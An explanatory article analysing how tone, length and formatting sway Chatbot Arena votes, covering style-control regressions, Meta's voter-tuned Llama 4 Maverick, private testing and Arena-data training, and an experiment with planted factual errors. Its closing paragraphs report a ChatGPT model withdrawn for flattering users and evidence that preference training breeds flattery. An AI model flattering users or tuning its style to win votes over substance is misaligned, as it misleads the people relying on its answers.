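Style control did not account for Llama 3's cheerful tone, the trait people had noticed first. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published by Chen, Chiang and colleagues in April 2025, added tone and emoji count to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject matter.

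Before any adjustment, tone seemed to matter a great deal. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, positive answers 59% and very negative answers 54%. Chen and colleagues suspected that very negative answers did well because some users asked for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me".

In the regression, the effect of tone nearly vanished. The weights were 0.0285 for a very positive tone and −0.0258 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. Raising "very positive" by one unit and lowering "neutral" by one unit would together increase the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 51.4%. Emojis also had almost no effect.

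Part of the gap between 64% and 51.4% comes from the units. Each weight is for a one-unit change in a normalised feature, and going from neutral to very positive may be a change of more than one unit. But even if it were three units on both features, the chance of winning would be only 54%.

The rest comes from which models wrote the cheerful answers. Chen and colleagues had noticed that recent models were more expressive than older ones. Recent models also tend to be better, so a very positive answer often came from the stronger model. The simple win rate counts that model's whole advantage as an effect of tone, while the regression separates the two. Cheerful answers also seem to have been longer or more heavily formatted. When the authors removed those features from the regression, the weight for a very positive tone rose from 0.0285 to 0.0419, so about a third of the larger figure reflected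 length and formatting.

The 64% is therefore much too high as an estimate of how much a cheerful tone helps. The regression could underestimate the effect, because it can separate a model's tone from its quality only where the tone varies, and a model that is cheerful in nearly every answer varies little. Still, the small weight on tone agrees with VibeCheck's near-zero coefficient for friendliness and with LMSYS's original remark that the differences were small. Friendliness was Llama 3's most noticeable trait, but the voting data give little reason to think it explains the model's wins.

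### Bias or quality

LMSYS justified style control with an example of two hypothetical models. One is accurate and good at code but terse, while the other is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery answers in attractive formatting. If voters prefer the second, a reader of the leaderboard may choose the worse model. On this view, style is a distortion to remove, and LMSYS hoped the adjusted scores would better reflect a model's "intrinsic ability".

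Dunlap and colleagues started from the opposite position, that the way a model writes is part of what makes it useful. They thought that Llama 3's friendliness might suit customer service, for example, while Claude's more formal manner might suit coding. In another experiment, they compared GPT-4o's and Llama 405B's answers to mathematics problems that both models had solved correctly. A panel of two LLM judges preferred GPT-4o's answer 76% of the time. GPT-4o was one of the judges, which makes the result less convincing, but it's easy to believe that one correct explanation can be better than another.

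Length is the hardest style feature to control for. LMSYS acknowledged that a model that writes out its reasoning on a difficult problem produces a longer and often better answer. Another model may reach the same length by padding. Style control makes the same adjustment for length in both cases, so it penalises the first model for something users have good reason to want. LMSYS conceded that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

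The right ranking depends on how the answers will be used. Someone who reads them all day can reasonably count a clear layout as a merit, but it is no use to a developer whose program extracts one number from each answer. The adjusted ranking is the better guide to the question critics asked in 2024, whether Llama 3 really knew as much as its rivals, but it doesn't measure knowledge. It corrects only for four countable features, not for votes won by a confident, well-argued mistake of normal length.

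Some of what style fails to predict in the votes must be individual taste, and some is carelessness, so it can't all be counted as substance. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 report on more than 100,000 comparisons, found that the accuracy of predicting people's preferences levelled off at 66%. It also found that people rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that training a model on their pooled preferences would still make it flatter users.

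All the evidence so far is observational. The researchers studied answers as the models had written them, so friendlier or longer answers also differed from their rivals in content, and regression cannot adjust for differences that nobody measured. LMSYS and Chen and colleagues both acknowledged this limitation. LMSYS proposed follow-up randomised trials in which the experimenters would set the style of each answer.

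## When style was changed on purpose: Llama 4 and controlled tests

LMSYS proposed a trial that would change only the style of an answer, so any difference in the votes would come from style. Sorting existing votes can't ensure that style is the only difference, no matter how many votes there are. Meta unintentionally came closer to such a trial in April 2025, when two versions of the same new model appeared on the Arena within days of each other.

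### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Its mid-size model, Maverick, quickly took second place on the Arena with a score of 1417, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta's announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the model people could download. The fine print described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality".

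In an 8 April statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model it had entered was customised "to optimize for human preference". They also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, announced policy changes and added the downloadable version to the site. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to an update to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

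Reports at the time put the released version's score at 1273. If that figure is right, the experimental version had a lead of 144 points and would win about 70% of battles between the two:

1 / (1 + 10^(−144/400)) ≈ 0.70

The fall of 30 places makes the difference sound larger than it was, because the models' scores were close together. The Decoder pointed out that even the widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below the older Qwen 2.5. But 144 points is still a large gap between two models with the same name.

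A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants", and that this one was a chat-optimised version that also performed well on the Arena. Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules. But the score was useless to anyone choosing a model, as Willison complained, because they couldn't get the version that was tested.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more candid at the end of the month. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview published by Patel, he said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version was not tuned this way. He also said that optimising too much for benchmarks of this kind had "led us astray", because it hadn't produced the most usage or the best feedback in Meta's own products. Zuckerberg had a reason to play down a leaderboard on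 which the released model was doing badly, and he gave no figures. But Meta could compare Arena results with how people used its products, which few outsiders could do.

### What differed between the versions

The 2,000 published battles let outsiders compare the two versions directly. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) gave the released version the same prompts that the experimental version had answered. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then decided which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, or answered "both" or "neither".

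They summarised the results with a measure called strength:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer over the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance. Chance agreement here is one half, so if the judge picked the experimental version in a share p of those pairs, κ = 2p − 1.

Suppose the judge finds one answer more enthusiastic in 80 of 100 pairs, and picks the experimental version in 60 of those 80. Relevance is then 0.8, p is 0.75, κ is 0.5 and strength is 0.4. Strength also equals the share of all pairs in which the experimental version was more enthusiastic (60%) minus the share in which it was less so (20%). A strength of 0.97 therefore means that the experimental version showed more of the trait in at least 97% of pairs.

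Findeis and colleagues applied the same measure to 10,000 English Arena conversations, collected between June and August 2024, to see which traits went with winning votes. The table compares the two sets of results. Any trait outside the five that voters rewarded most had a strength in the votes of at most 0.10, the lowest value among those five.

| Trait | Experimental version compared with released version | Winning answers in 2024 votes |
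|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 | 0.10 or less |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 | 0.10 or less |
| More engaged with the user | 0.95 | 0.10 or less |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 | 0.10 or less |
| More concise | −0.75 | −0.09 |
| More avoidant | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Readier to admit limits | −0.03 | −0.05 |

On all four traits with a figure in both columns, the experimental version differed from the released one in the direction that voters had favoured a year earlier. The sizes of the figures aren't comparable across the columns, because one shows how consistently two models differed and the other shows how often a trait coincided with a vote.

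Structured formatting had the highest strength in the votes, at 0.17, followed by verbosity and then factual correctness, at 0.11. The correctness figure is based on Gemini's judgment of which answer was more correct, not on fact-checking. Findeis and colleagues stress that these figures are correlations, so voters may not have meant to reward any particular trait.

The experimental version's style made it somewhat worse at keeping to the output format a user had asked for (−0.14).

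The Maverick case shows that a developer can gain many points by tuning for voters, but not which change produced the gain. Length, layout and tone all changed together, and the tuning may also have made the answers better or worse in substance. Length alone probably doesn't explain the 144-point gap. LMSYS estimated in 2024 that one unit of extra length adds about 43 points, so the gap would require more than three units. Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, moved the experimental version only from second to fifth place. The rest of its advantage must have come from something the adjustment doesn't count, possibly liveliness or better content.

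### Twenty-seven private versions

Meta had also had many chances to learn what voters liked. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled battles on the Arena between January and March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased Meta models and ten from Google being tested under false names. Another 16 from Meta were on the Arena's board for models that accept images. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

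Private testing can raise a published score in two ways, one of which is luck. Every score contains some random error, so a developer that tests many versions and publishes only the highest score will usually publish one with an error in its favour. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but a developer that can publish the higher score still benefits from the noise.

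The size of this benefit is disputed. In one part of their paper, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but in another they report about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that the result depended on how much the simulated models varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

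LMArena's figure looks like a more realistic estimate of the effect of luck alone. The scores of the two identical copies were uncertain by about 20 points either way. If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good and their scores as uncertain as those of the copies, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high on average, a small part of Maverick's 144-point gap.

The other way is to find a version that voters really do prefer, an advantage that doesn't disappear with more votes. Singh and colleagues also entered two different candidates for a larger Cohere model, each slightly better on different benchmarks, which scored 1097 and 1059. With intervals of 20 to 30 points, some of that difference may be noise too, but a developer can gain more by choosing between different models than between copies of the same one.

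LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It argued that any substantial rise in score requires a substantial improvement in the model. But we can't tell from the score whether a wordier, more excitable Maverick was an improvement.

Singh and colleagues and LMArena also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues said that only a few companies seemed to know they could test many versions at once. LMArena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could do the same, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It did agree to label some scores as provisional, and since September 2025 it has marked the score of any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. This deals with scores that were high by luck, but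 a developer can still pick the version with the most popular style.

### Answers with planted errors

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), a controlled experiment, came closer to testing the complaint that voters reward confident mistakes. Wu and Aji took 40 general questions from a set used to test Vicuna, leaving out mathematics, coding and creative writing. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each question, covering six types of answer at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. One type was correct, three had increasingly serious factual errors, and two had a language learner's mistakes. They then edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed its instructions.

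The serious errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji paired every version with every other, in both orders, which gave 5,280 pairs. They hired 377 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and made them wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Twenty expert raters, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 pairs. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings, which use the same scale as Arena scores.

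| Version of the answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

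In the crowd's ratings, a full-length answer lost 66 points for several major errors, 76 for grammatical mistakes, and 121 for being cut to half its length. With these ratings, a correct full-length answer would beat one with several major errors only 59% of the time, and the one with major errors would beat a correct answer half as long 58% of the time.

Wu and Aji concluded that raters judged factual errors less harshly than brevity or bad grammar. The crowd raters' scores convincingly support the claim about brevity. The claim about grammar is weaker because it relies on a ten-point difference that could easily be chance, and raters penalized spelling mistakes less than major factual errors.

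The conclusion doesn't hold for how the experts rated major errors. Major errors lowered an answer's rating by 270 points, twice as much as halving its length did, so a correct answer would beat a seriously wrong one 83% of the time. Each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so smaller differences in their ratings are unreliable, but this one is large.

Findeis and colleagues found that experts also preferred longer answers, but less strongly than non-experts, in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 comparisons that both groups judged. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts and 0.37 for non-experts.

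The crowd may have noticed the errors and not minded, or may have missed them. Wu and Aji tested this indirectly by asking raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. GPT-4 became much better at judging factual accuracy, but the crowd did not improve significantly. People who had noticed the errors and forgiven them should have marked the answers down when asked about accuracy alone, so most of the crowd had probably not checked.

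Arena users may do better than these raters. They vote on questions they chose to ask, often on subjects they know, and Chiang and colleagues found that these votes agreed well with expert opinion. In Wu and Aji's experiment, the crowd barely agreed with the experts (κ = 0.08). A 50-word answer also has room for less information, so brevity is not only a matter of style. The experiment shows that ordinary readers can overlook even absurd errors in fluent text, but it doesn't measure how often this happens on the Arena.

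### Training on Arena data

Besides choosing between finished models, developers can train on Arena prompts, because a company that serves its own model to the Arena sees every prompt the site sends it. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

To estimate how much such data helps, they trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They tested each copy on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each copy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which Llama 3 had trailed its rivals.

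| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had improved at the Arena's kind of test but not in general. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show how models would score on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its rankings of models correlate very closely with the Arena's. But that correlation came from comparing existing models and may not hold for models trained on this kind of data.

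The evidence for overfitting is also weaker than the contrast suggests. MMLU tests knowledge, which a short round of training on conversations is unlikely to add. Testing writing or advice on prompts from outside the Arena would have been more informative. The researchers also didn't try an equal amount of conversation data from another source, which might have helped just as much. The experiment does show that a little training on the right data can greatly improve results on Arena-style prompts, which makes Zuckerberg's "relatively easy" claim more believable.

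### Votes as a training signal

Companies also use comparisons like the Arena's to train chatbots. People choose between two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model rates highly. A slight preference for long answers adds a few points on a leaderboard, but training applies that preference repeatedly and can make a chatbot consistently wordy. Arena voters' preference for verbosity in 2024 was modest, yet the version of Maverick that Meta tuned for conversation was wordier than the released one almost every time.

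Users can also come to dislike the habit. Findeis and colleagues give the example of a ChatGPT model that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. They use the example to show that developers need better ways to measure a model's personality, and it doesn't establish that votes caused the flattery. One reason to think votes could cause it is Prolific's finding that training a model on people's pooled preferences would make it flatter them.
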